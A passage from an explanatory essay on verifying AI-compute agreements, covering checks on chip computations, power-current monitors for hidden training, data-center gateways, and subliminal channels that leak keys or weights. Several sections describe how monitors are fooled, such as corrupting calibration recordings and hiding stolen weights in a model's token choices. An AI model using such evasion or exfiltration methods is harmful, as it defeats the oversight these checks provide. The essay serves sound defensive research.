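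Another solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes that operators record everything that affects the order of additions and avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. It argues that during ordinary use of a model, only the number of requests processed together varies, so the extra record is small. A second machine could then reproduce the original results bit for bit. This would work for recomputation but not for Freivalds' test, which does the arithmetic in a different order by design.

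### A slow chip that checks a fast one

More general methods can check computations other than matrix multiplication. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers a government that can make chips at home only with old technology. At the time, only five countries had top-end foundries. India's own technology was 25 years behind, and about 100 million times worse as measured by chip area multiplied by energy use. The paper proposes that such a government order a fast chip from an untrusted foundry and check its computations with a slow chip from a trusted one.

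The Zebra system divides a computation into layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip returns an answer, and the slow chip sends it random challenges about each layer, starting at the output. Each reply reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input remains, which the slow chip can check directly. The slow chip always accepts a correct answer and almost always rejects a false one, no matter how powerful the fast chip is.

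Wahby and colleagues designed both chips and estimated their resource use with simulations, assuming a 350 nanometer process for the trusted chip and a 7 nanometer process for the untrusted one. They compared Zebra with a trusted 350 nanometer chip that did the whole computation alone. The two used roughly the same resources on a mathematical transform of about a thousand points, and Zebra was two to three times more efficient on larger transforms. Zebra outperformed the single chip only when the untrusted chip's technology was more than ten years newer and the computation had tens of thousands of operations.

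Even then, Zebra used orders of magnitude more energy than running the fast chip without checking it. Most of that energy went to the slow chip, which was built with older technology. For a transform of 8,192 points, the slow chip's calculations used about 17,000 microjoules and the fast chip's about 150. The slow chip also needed a supply of secret challenges prepared in advance. At 10,000 computations a second, a 10-terabyte drive of challenges would last about a day, after which somebody trustworthy would have to deliver another.

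Zebra would suit AI badly because neural networks use comparisons and ordinary computer numbers, both of which make its circuits much larger. Petrie and Aarne guessed that developers would tolerate an overhead of 20% at most, which rules out proving everything this way.

Proving a random sample is more realistic. The LessWrong draft considers zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an owner prove that a model produced an answer without revealing the model. One existing system takes about 803 seconds of GPU time per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answered 17 billion requests and all the sampled proofs succeeded, an auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the draft estimates that each proof would take ten times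 as much GPU time.

### Which hardware should do the checking?

An FPGA's regular structure might make it easier to inspect. Petrie and Aarne point out that it can also run the same logic in many different arrangements. If its users changed the arrangement from time to time, a trojan aimed at one circuit would probably miss it after the change. Outsiders could audit each configuration, but they would still have to trust the fixed circuits that load the configuration and connect the logic blocks.

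Kütt and Glaser tried this kind of hardware for nuclear warhead inspections. According to Hackaday (2018), they built their first detector around an FPGA board but judged it too complex to verify. They switched to the 6502, a 1970s processor that also ran early Apple computers. It is so primitive that "scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit", Kütt said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). Its 8-micron process is nominally almost 300 times coarser than a 28-nanometer one.

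The processor's age is a second advantage. Glaser (2018) argues in *Hardware Security at the Limit* that hidden switches are less of a worry in hardware designed before anyone imagined using it for such sensitive measurements. That applies only to the original design. Somebody could alter a chip later, so inspectors would still have to check the chips they use.

Kütt and Glaser's prototype did all its processing on an Apple IIe and could detect subtle differences between radiation signatures in two or three minutes. That is fast enough for inspecting a warhead, but the same computer would be too slow to check an AI chip. Its 6502 processor runs at about one megahertz. Even if it completed one operation per cycle, which it can't, one round of Freivalds' test on the 10,000 × 10,000 matrices would take ten minutes, while an H100 might do the multiplication itself in a millisecond.

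The LessWrong draft tries to get around this by having a second fast, untrusted chip repeat the calculation. A small trusted device, perhaps an FPGA, would send that chip the inputs but not the answer the owner had claimed, so the chip couldn't simply copy it. The trusted device would then compare the two answers. It would need to do little more than compare bits and manage memory. But if both fast chips came from the same maker, the same trojan could make them give the same wrong answer.

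### What correct answers leave open

Even if a checker confirmed every declared result, the AI chip could also have done undeclared work. For example, if the declared jobs kept the chip busy 60% of the time, its owner could secretly train a model in the remaining 40%. To rule this out, an inspector has to show that the chip had no spare capacity or that nothing else ran on it.

The LessWrong draft suggests filling a machine's unused memory with random data. The inspector would then ask for randomly chosen pieces and time the replies, because fetching them from somewhere else would take longer. If the data filled all the spare memory, there would be no room to store a model for hidden training. The draft estimates that filling the fast memory of a group of several hundred chips would take tens of minutes, or hours if their solid-state drives had to be filled too. Petrie and Aarne mention a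 related difficulty, which is that the guarantee processor may be unable to recompute a result that depends on something stored inside the AI chip that it can't read.

Correct results also don't show that the chip has kept its data secret. Zebra's guarantee assumes that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one, and Wahby and colleagues leave enforcing this to others.

Correct results also do not show that the chip will keep working, since a kill switch could still be triggered later. Wahby and colleagues suggest that the checker may need a fail-safe in case the fast chip does not respond, but a fail-safe would not replace the lost computing power. Recomputation would therefore not have settled China's worry about the H20.

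### Monitoring from outside the chip

If the main concern is hidden work, inspectors could attach their own instruments to the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy data passing between chips, and analog sensors measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

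Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, while outside devices could be fitted to insecure chips already in use. They class flexHEG as a kind of network tap. With analog sensors, a separate trusted cluster would rerun parts of the declared work, and inspectors would check that the declared jobs added up to the total computing estimated from the sensor readings. They expect that owners could probably get around both the on-chip and outside layers until researchers make substantial progress.

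*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of the data center that hashes everything entering or leaving. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later demand that the owner submit the matching data to a secure facility to be checked. If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who make 3,200 random demands have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

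In this design, each side has to trust only its own electronics and some simple optical parts that both can inspect. The inspectors' device sends its hashes along an optical fiber, and a passive splitter gives the owner an identical copy of the signal. The owner can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the device is sending nothing else. The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving through the network, but it does not directly prevent the training. It also depends on guards or cameras to stop anyone from carrying the results out or adding another cable.

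Power sensors could detect the training itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the current patterns of the declared work (answering requests and sitting idle) and flagged anything different. Without having been given any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

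Earlier classifiers learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that one by Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar types of model. Its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator diluted a light form of fine-tuning with other work, although a second test raised it to at least 98%. Kimpson's approach is harder to fool in this way because hidden work must resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training.

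The experiment was small, with one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test whether an operator could fool the detector by adjusting the disguise. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them before investigating.

The system also depends on good recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm sounded almost constantly whenever the GPU was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Corrupted recordings are more dangerous. The software uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of recordings in the second set raised the threshold so much that, in one run where training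 shared the GPU with declared work, the monitor missed all the training. The monitor still caught undisguised training more than 99% of the time and raised no extra alarms on declared work, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

Inspectors would therefore have to be sure that nobody was training a model while they made the recordings, before they had a working monitor to detect it. Filling the GPU's spare memory with random data might help, because the inspectors would need to do it only during the recording session.

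## Could an approved mechanism still leak secrets?

A verification device has to send some information out of the data center, or inspectors would learn nothing from it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a statement that a model took less than X FLOP to train. Sending it is authorized reporting, because both sides have agreed to the statement and the owner can read it before it leaves.

Neither the inspector nor the owner could tell a statement with a hidden signal from an ordinary one. Suppose the last eight bits of the statement's signature match eight bits of an encryption key. The inspector's software accepts the signature, the owner's engineers see an ordinary statement, and a spy who knows where to look learns part of the key. Reading the firmware might expose code that does this, but a trojan in the finished chip could leak the bits in the same way. The owner therefore needs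 to know how much a dishonest device could leak even if somebody checks every message.

| Where a signal could hide | How a device could use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Message contents | Choose the last digits of a total, or a "random" serial number | Rounding, and numbers that the owner assigns |
| Random values in signatures | Try different values until the signature contains the right bits | Signatures with only one valid form |
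| Timing | Reply a few milliseconds early or late | A gateway that releases messages on a fixed schedule |
| Power use | Switch between heavy and light work | Coarse or delayed power readings |
| Physical emissions | Vary radio noise, heat, sound or an indicator light | Shielding and distance |

The contents of a message can have enough room to hide a secret. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations, each interlock generates its own 16-byte session number, and a signed certificate can include the detailed log. If that log leaves the building, two session numbers are enough to carry a 256-bit key. The owner could prevent this by assigning the numbers itself or by letting only the total count out.

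A spy can also use verification sensors to receive secrets from inside a data center. Baker and colleagues say that states should extensively vet and constrain power meters and other sensors. A trojan in an AI chip could send one bit a second by switching between heavy and light work, and the inspectors' meter would record the pattern. A 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Hourly averages would hide the pattern, but they would also hide the details that a monitor like Kimpson's needs to recognize training, so analysis of the detailed readings would have to happen inside the building.

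To prevent accidental leaks, Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to do its cryptography without revealing information through timing or power use. If the processor authenticates only a random sample of network traffic, they would probably keep its cryptographic circuits running constantly so that an attacker could not tell which blocks it had picked. These precautions protect an honest device from eavesdroppers. Their report does not discuss subliminal channels, in which a dishonest device hides information inside a valid cryptographic message.

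### Missile silos and prisoners

The subliminal channel comes from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages from the silos needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, discovered that such signatures could carry extra information that no one could detect.

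ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) gives more detail from a longer version of Simmons's account. The Americans planned to drive missiles and dummies between silos so that the Soviets could never know where the real ones were. Each silo would hold a sealed unit with a missile sensor, a transmitter and a cryptographic module that the Soviets had built. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so a module that hid ten bits in its reply could have revealed which silo it was in.

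The National Security Agency thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost, not the flaw. Some details are doubtful because he wrote the account about 20 years later, using notes he no longer fully understood. One of the blog's readers questioned whether the plan concerned Minuteman missiles.

Simmons presented the problem to other cryptographers as a story about two prisoners in separate cells who can communicate only through the warden's agents. The warden reads every message, allows only harmless ones, and hopes to trick a prisoner with a forgery. The prisoners therefore insist on authenticating their messages and hide their escape plan in the authentication. In the treaty version, the warden is the country hosting the sensor, and the prisoners are the sensor and the country that built it.

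The host's main protection is a rule that the sensor may authenticate its messages but must not keep them secret from the host. If the sensor and its builder share a single key, the host can't have that key in advance, because it could then forge messages. It has to forward each message unread and check it afterwards. With public-key cryptography, the host can read each message before forwarding it but still can't forge one. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia report, recommends public-key methods for monitoring that involves many countries.

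A host can read a message and still pass on a secret hidden in it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which a sensor sends 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros, all encrypted. The zeros show that the message is genuine, because a random forgery would decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros only once in 65,536 attempts. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of either one to the same message. The sensor uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host decrypts the message, finds what it expected, and passes the hidden bit along.

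In this example, the hidden bit makes forgery slightly easier because it doubles the number of acceptable messages, so a random forgery succeeds once in 32,768 attempts. Digital signatures turned out to be much better for the smuggler, because they contain spare bits that don't contribute to security.

### Two valid signatures for one message

Simmons showed this with a signature scheme by Taher ElGamal, a forerunner of several in common use. The signer has a secret number u and publishes a prime p, a base w, and k = wᵘ mod p. To sign a message m:

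1. The signer picks a random number r and computes x = wʳ mod p.
2. It finds the number y for which m = ux + ry mod (p − 1).
3. It sends m with the signature (x, y), and anyone can check that wᵐ = kˣxʸ mod p.

The check works for any suitable r, so it cannot show how the signer chose r. For example, if p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, then k = 17. For the message 19, r = 3 gives the signature (10, 5) and r = 21 gives (14, 13). Both are valid, because both sides of the check equal 7 in each case.

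To send the hidden number 3, the device uses 3 as r. A receiver who knows u can rearrange the equation in step 2 to get 5r = 19 − 70 mod 22, which gives r = 3. Anyone else would have to work backwards from x to r, which is easy when p is 23 but infeasible at the sizes used in practice. According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

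This method requires the receiver to know the device's signing key, which a dishonest manufacturer might have kept. In a slower method that doesn't require the signing key, the device tries random values of r until the signature ends in the eight bits it has to send, which takes 256 attempts on average. If the device first encrypts those bits with a key that the spy knows, the endings look random to statistical tests. Simmons found that detecting a subliminal channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

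### What eight bits an hour can carry

An auditor who can't detect a covert channel can still work out its capacity. For example, if each device sends one signed attestation an hour and each attestation can hide 8 bits, the channel can leak up to 192 bits per device per day.

| Secret | Size | One device | 100,000 devices working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a large training run has started | 1 bit | 1 hour | 1 hour |
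| Which of 1,000 sites a chip is in | 10 bits | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 32 hours | 1 hour |
| A page of notes on a training method | 24,000 bits | 4 months | 1 hour |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | 114 million years | 1,100 years |

A bandwidth limit therefore protects weights very well but barely protects keys or locations. It protects the weights only if it covers the whole data center. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal would indicate tampering. If 100,000 chips each signed one signal per minute, and each signature hid 256 bits, the data center would leak a terabyte in about seven months.

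A leaked key can also expose the weights indirectly. A spy who has recorded encrypted traffic between AI chips needs only the session key to read it, so a channel that leaks 8 bits an hour through attestations could expose terabytes of data after 32 hours. If the devices generated a new, independent key every hour, the channel could leak only one key in 32. But if they calculated all the session keys from one master key, leaking the master key would expose all the traffic.

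### Removing the device's choices

A device can hide a message in what it sends only if it can choose what to send or when to send it. If it could have sent only one valid message, at one time, the receiver learns nothing extra from getting it.

Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each message. In a common form of RSA, for example, the signature is the number s for which sᵉ equals the message's hash modulo n, where e and n are public. Only one s works if the maker generated the key properly, but a badly made key might allow several, so the owner needs proof that the key is well formed. With that proof, the owner can check the signature before forwarding it and know that no other would have passed.

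A future quantum computer could break RSA, but the main standards for quantum-resistant signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, let the signer choose random values. A treaty could use RSA for routine attestations, because the answer to a challenge only has to withstand the computers that exist at the time. It could use a quantum-resistant scheme for firmware signatures, which are much rarer.

A manufacturer might instead promise that its device is deterministic, meaning it calculates r from the message and its secret key rather than choosing it at random. An outsider usually can't check this, because repeating the calculation requires the secret key. Asking the device to sign the same message twice doesn't help much, because a device built to leak a key can still give the same answer every time. It could use the message's hash to select one of the 32 bytes in a stolen key, then search in a fixed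 order for a signature ending in that byte. This would leak the key in about 130 attestations on average.

Jointly generated randomness is easier to check. The device picks a secret number, say 8, and sends 5⁸ mod 23, which is 16. The owner's gateway, a small computer at the edge of the data center, then picks 5 and sends it to the device, which must sign with r = 8 + 5 = 13. The gateway checks that x equals 16 × 5⁵ mod 23, or 21. The gateway never learns the device's secret number, so it can't work out the signing key, and the device has to commit to that number before seeing the gateway's. However, a device that can claim an error and start again can keep restarting until it gets a useful result, so the owner has to count the errors.

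The gateway could also alter messages on the way out. In 2015 the cryptographers Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced the cryptographic reverse firewall, which rerandomizes outgoing messages without holding any secret keys. In Simmons's example with two encryption keys, such a firewall would randomly replace one valid ciphertext with the other, making the hidden bit random. This works only if the scheme lets an outsider turn one valid message into another. Most signature schemes don't, because a signature is meant to fail verification if anybody changes it.

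The inspector doesn't have to trust either kind of gateway, because if the owner's gateway corrupts a statement, the device's signature no longer matches. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 Sandia paper, applies a similar idea to the whole monitoring system. Its scheme links separate authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge data undetectably unless all the parties collude. The paper calls this a "complete technical solution", but it deals only with data manipulation and assumes a working sensor.

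Duplicate chips would only partly solve this problem. Comparing their outputs, as Aarne and Petrie propose, works for a total or a yes-or-no answer. But the chips sign with different keys, so their signatures will always differ, and comparing them can't show whether either contains a hidden message. To rule this out, the chips would have to generate their random values together or use a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message for each key. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) addresses the broader problem of building secure cryptographic hardware from untrusted components.

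### Controlling when messages leave

A device that can send its reply at any millisecond within a one-second window has 1,000 options, so the timing of each reply can leak almost 10 bits, more than the 8 bits in the signature example. The gateway can prevent this by holding every reply until a fixed time. It can also pad replies to the same length so that their size reveals nothing.

A data diode, which is a one-way link, can deliver licences to a device without letting anything out. But a device that makes claims about its work must also be able to send them out. A second diode, pointing outward, would stop a spy from using that path to send commands to a trojan, though it would not remove secrets hidden in the claims.

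The owner could also deliver the claims itself, as certificates signed by the guarantee processor. The owner would then have time to examine each certificate before sending it and could limit how many it sends. If the devices combined their results into one certificate a month with room for 8 hidden bits, a 256-bit key would take 32 months to leak. However, inspectors might not learn about a violation until the end of the month.

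None of these measures helps if the device openly encrypts data for the wrong recipient. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer and a spy agency could together produce valid attestations for a fake secure processor and add it to a network, possibly without detection. In a flexHEG cluster, other devices would then send the fake one their session keys. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring production publish its own table of genuine devices and their public keys, so that third parties can compare the tables and notice a fake device that appears in only one.

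### Hiding weights in a chatbot's answers

Recent research has applied the same principle to a much larger channel, the text that language models send to their users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and hides the model's weights in its ordinary answers. A language model usually picks each token, a word or part of a word, at random from several likely ones. The attacker can instead use the stolen data to make that choice. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, the attacker could extract a terabyte of weights in about a day.

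The software normally calculates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so a separate, secured server can run the model again with the same seed and check whether each token is the one the model should have picked. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the server can process all the tokens at once. But rounding differences sometimes change which token an uncompromised server picks, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can hide data in them.

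In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. At that rate, stealing the terabyte would take more than 200 days, by which time the model might be worth much less. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) extends this work with statistical tests that remain valid however often the monitor checks the results.

The method needs a seed that the attacker can't choose, because otherwise the seeds could carry data. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude cases where a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior. As with the hourly attestations, the remaining leak is slow for stealing weights but fast enough for stealing keys. Half a percent of 1,000 gigabytes a day is 5 gigabytes, and at that rate a 256-bit key takes less than a millisecond to send.

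### A red light or a green light

Measuring a warhead's radiation can reveal its design, so nuclear inspectors have tried to limit leaks with an information barrier, which keeps the detailed measurement inside a sealed system and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron distinguish certification, which assures the host that the system protects its secrets, from authentication, which assures the inspector that the answer is true.

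In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an information barrier, a system that measured a classified plutonium component but displayed only whether it passed tests of six properties. One test was whether the component contained more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The British–Norwegian instrument, with its red and green lights, was also an information barrier.

These trials showed that engineers could turn a secret measurement into a usable answer. They did not settle how an inspector could be sure the light was correct, because the barrier that hides the secret also hides how the machine reached its answer. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) defines authentication as covering both the equipment and its data. Inspectors need confidence that the equipment reports accurately, and that the data came from that equipment in the right period and has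 not been changed since. A signature can help authenticate the data but can't show that the detector is working properly.

A flexHEG certificate that reads "less than X FLOP" is a kind of information barrier. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model running locally could review a workload's records. The owner could then see that the review sent out nothing else.

Even honest yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector is allowed to keep asking questions. Suppose a training run used between zero and 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who asks whether the total is below half of 10²⁶, then halves the remaining range with each question, will know the total to within about 10²³ operations after ten answers. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the thresholds in advance and limit the number of questions.

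### Can anyone prove that nothing leaks?

It is possible to prove that a message's contents leak no secrets, but the owner must be able to predict every field, the signature must have only one valid form, and the gateway must fix the message's length and timing. The device can then vary only whether it replies.

The device can still leak information by choosing when not to reply. If the owner tolerates one missed reply a month, the device can pick any of about 720 hours to miss, or none, which conveys about 9.5 bits. Leaking a 256-bit key this way would take 27 months. The owner could reduce the leak further by investigating every missed reply, but AI chips break down too often for the owner to treat each failure as an attack.

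The owner can only estimate an upper limit on how much information leaks through power use and physical emissions. Shielding weakens a radio signal but doesn't eliminate it, and engineers can measure only the kinds of emission they have thought of. A proof about the messages also doesn't cover secrets still in the memory of a device that a technician later removes for repair.

A company trying to protect its model weights could accept a leak of 10 bits a month, but a government trying to hide which of its data centers does military work might not, because a single missed reply could identify one site out of 700.

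## Does publishing the design help attackers?

An owner can look for covert channels only if it knows how the device works, but that knowledge also helps anyone trying to break the device. The flexHEG plan would publish everything except the keys, so attackers could study the design for as long as they liked.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version, that a system's security must depend only on its keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. He adds that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A key is usually easy to replace because its owner can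 choose another, but the wiring of a chip is not.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagrees with the common reading of the principle as an instruction to publish. In a comment quoted by the wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, he points out that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret", only that the system should stay secure if the enemy has a copy. A designer could prepare for that and still withhold the drawings as an extra obstacle. According to the same article, British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine faced this kind of obstacle because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. But the article warns against relying on such secrets.

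### Why hardware may be different

Mathematicians can study a cipher for decades, become fairly confident that no attack is much faster than trying every key, and calculate how long trying every key would take. Nobody can calculate how long a tamper-responsive enclosure would resist attack, because that depends on whether someone will think of a tool that gets past the sensors.

Secrecy can also make attacks more expensive. Suppose each failed attempt destroys a $30,000 device, and an attacker needs 100 attempts without the design drawings but only ten with them. Withholding the drawings raises the cost from $300,000 to $3 million. A state could easily afford either amount, but the higher cost might deter a criminal group.

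Developers can patch firmware within days, but a flaw in the silicon or the casing remains until somebody replaces the part. If someone finds such a flaw in the published drawings and doesn't report it, every device in use could be vulnerable for years.

Makers of the best enclosures seem to agree with this reasoning. In April 2025, four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how these devices resist tampering. They think this is probably because hardware makers commonly rely on obscurity, in a field where attackers have a greater advantage than they do in cryptography. Laboratories licensed by the US government test the devices, but a rival state would not trust their results.

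An earlier IBM module, the 4758, is evidence for the other side. It was the first commercial product to reach the top rating, and engineers wrote extensively about its hardware and software. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson recalls that he and his students at Cambridge put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 but never worked out how to defeat the hardware. They did find that a programmer could make its banking software leak PINs and keys, and IBM fixed some of the bugs while keeping much the same design. A good enclosure can evidently withstand attack even when much has been published about it, although a university group has fewer resources than a state.

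### Who would learn the design anyway?

Aarne and Petrie defend openness by arguing that the main attackers would be the participating states, which would already know how the system works. They are discussing the procedures for overseeing production, but the argument applies at least as well to the device, because those states would review the design and take samples apart. Secrecy would mainly exclude independent researchers, who might report a flaw that every government had missed, or that one government had found and kept secret.

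The argument is weaker for attackers who have no seat at the review.

| Attacker | How it could learn an unpublished design | What publication would give it |
|---|---|---|
| A participating state | It takes part in the review | Almost nothing |
| A state outside the agreement | Spying, or taking devices apart | A saving of time and money |
| A company that owns the chips | Taking its own devices apart, or hiring people who worked on them | A smaller saving, since it has plenty of devices |
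| A criminal group | Buying a leaked file or a stolen device | Possibly an attack it could not otherwise afford |

Companies are well placed to attack a chip without its published design. A cloud company with 100,000 chips can sacrifice a few dozen and hire a laboratory to examine them. In 1991 IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations. Anderson considers this division dated, because outsiders now rent equipment that only funded organizations used to have. Thieves can also get a design before the chip goes into production. The trade site All About Circuits cites the European chipmaker NXP, which lost data to intruders.

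Closed products have a poor record against criminals, who benefit most when secrecy fails. Anderson describes how people reverse engineered car remote keys and the Mifare contactless card, though secrecy may have delayed this work. Each discovery worked on a whole class of devices, so car theft rose notably and many building locks and transport ticketing systems became insecure.

Publishing a finished attack is more dangerous than publishing a design, because people can use a working tool without understanding the system it defeats. Developers can publish the design without publishing attacks on it. Criminals who want to steal an AI model would also have to get a tool into a guarded data center, which is harder than walking up to a parked car.

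### The Clipper chip

Clipper, the American encryption chip of 1993, had to enforce a rule against its own user, as governance firmware must. The chip encrypted phone calls with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). At the start of each call, it sent an access field containing the call's key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. Two agencies each held half of the second key, so police with a wiretap could ask for both halves and decrypt the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid access field.

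The NSA classified the Skipjack cipher and the details of the law enforcement access field, but the government invited five outside experts to review the cipher. In their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) gave two reasons for the secrecy. If the cipher were public, a manufacturer could build compatible devices without police access. Publication might also reveal techniques that the NSA used in its classified ciphers. The reviewers concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy, so Skipjack satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle without being public.

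The reviewers met for three days in June and three in July, and reported a week later. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests on an NSA computer, with help from NSA staff. One reviewer also worked at AT&T on the telephone device that would contain the chip. The reviewers found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and left the rest of the system, including the access field, for a later report.

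Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw there in 1994. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he explains that the NSA had given him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. Using the card's ordinary interface, without opening the chip or learning how the cipher worked, he discovered that the 16-bit check on the access field was too short to keep out fakes. A modified device could use the strong encryption and talk to normal Clipper devices while sending police a useless field. The classification was meant to prevent such devices, but Blaze showed that someone could build one without knowing the secret.

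In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replied that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that the method took 28 minutes, too long to set up a phone call. NIST said government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the access feature and had accepted the risk. If so, secrecy had hidden the weakness only from the public and potential buyers.

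Blaze had the NSA's help, so the case is only partly a victory for outsiders over secrecy. Without the card, he would have had to extract a chip from a telephone and work out how to connect it to a computer. Blaze also thinks Clipper would have failed even without his paper, because storing everyone's keys was risky and dedicated hardware cost more than software. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned the chip.

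### A public standard that people suspected

Publication doesn't help much if nobody acts on what reviewers find. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, became a NIST standard in 2006. The following year, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret number that made its output, and so its users' encryption keys, predictable. But nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the agency had kept such a number.

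NIST left the method in the standard and did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had revived the suspicion. It removed the method in 2015. Public review had produced a clear warning in about a year, but NIST took six more years to respond.

Publishing this design did little to help other attackers, because only the holder of the secret number could exploit the weakness. Keeping it secret would have hidden the reason for suspicion from everyone else. Aarne and Petrie's proposal that designers justify every choice would have helped by requiring the NSA to explain the constants before anyone adopted them. A treaty would also need a rule for unsatisfactory explanations, such as letting any party block the component until somebody replaces it.

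### Paying people to attack a chip

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British company best known for small computers, published the permanent start-up code of its new RP2350 security chip and invited outsiders to attack it (Keysight, *Security Highlight*, 2025). The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's memory within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

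Four entries then succeeded, and Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company paid $20,000 for each. One attack restored debugging access that the chip's owner had disabled. Two others let the attacker run unsigned code, and the fourth came close to reading secrets directly from the memory cells. All four needed physical access. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found another way to reach protected data. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated both its defences and the cost of some attacks.

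For two of the four winning attacks, the company had no remedy for chips already sold. It released a revised chip, A4, in the summer of 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says the revision corrected three of the flaws in the start-up code and added new defences. The need for a new chip supports the argument that hardware is hard to repair, but the case also shows the value of looking for flaws early. If Raspberry Pi had kept quiet, the same flaws would have been in many more chips by the time somebody found them.

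The contest also affected companies that had not agreed to take part. The memory in the fourth attack was a standard component, and the security firm IOActive expects its technique to work on other memories of the same type, although it had tested only this one. Makers of closed chips and potential attackers therefore both learned of a possible weakness in those chips. The winners later described their methods and possible defences in a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues).

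In September 2026, the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, recovered a secret from the revised chip, A4. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) puts the cost of the equipment at about $250,000. That cost might deter someone from attacking a door lock, but it is trivial next to the price of a large AI data center.

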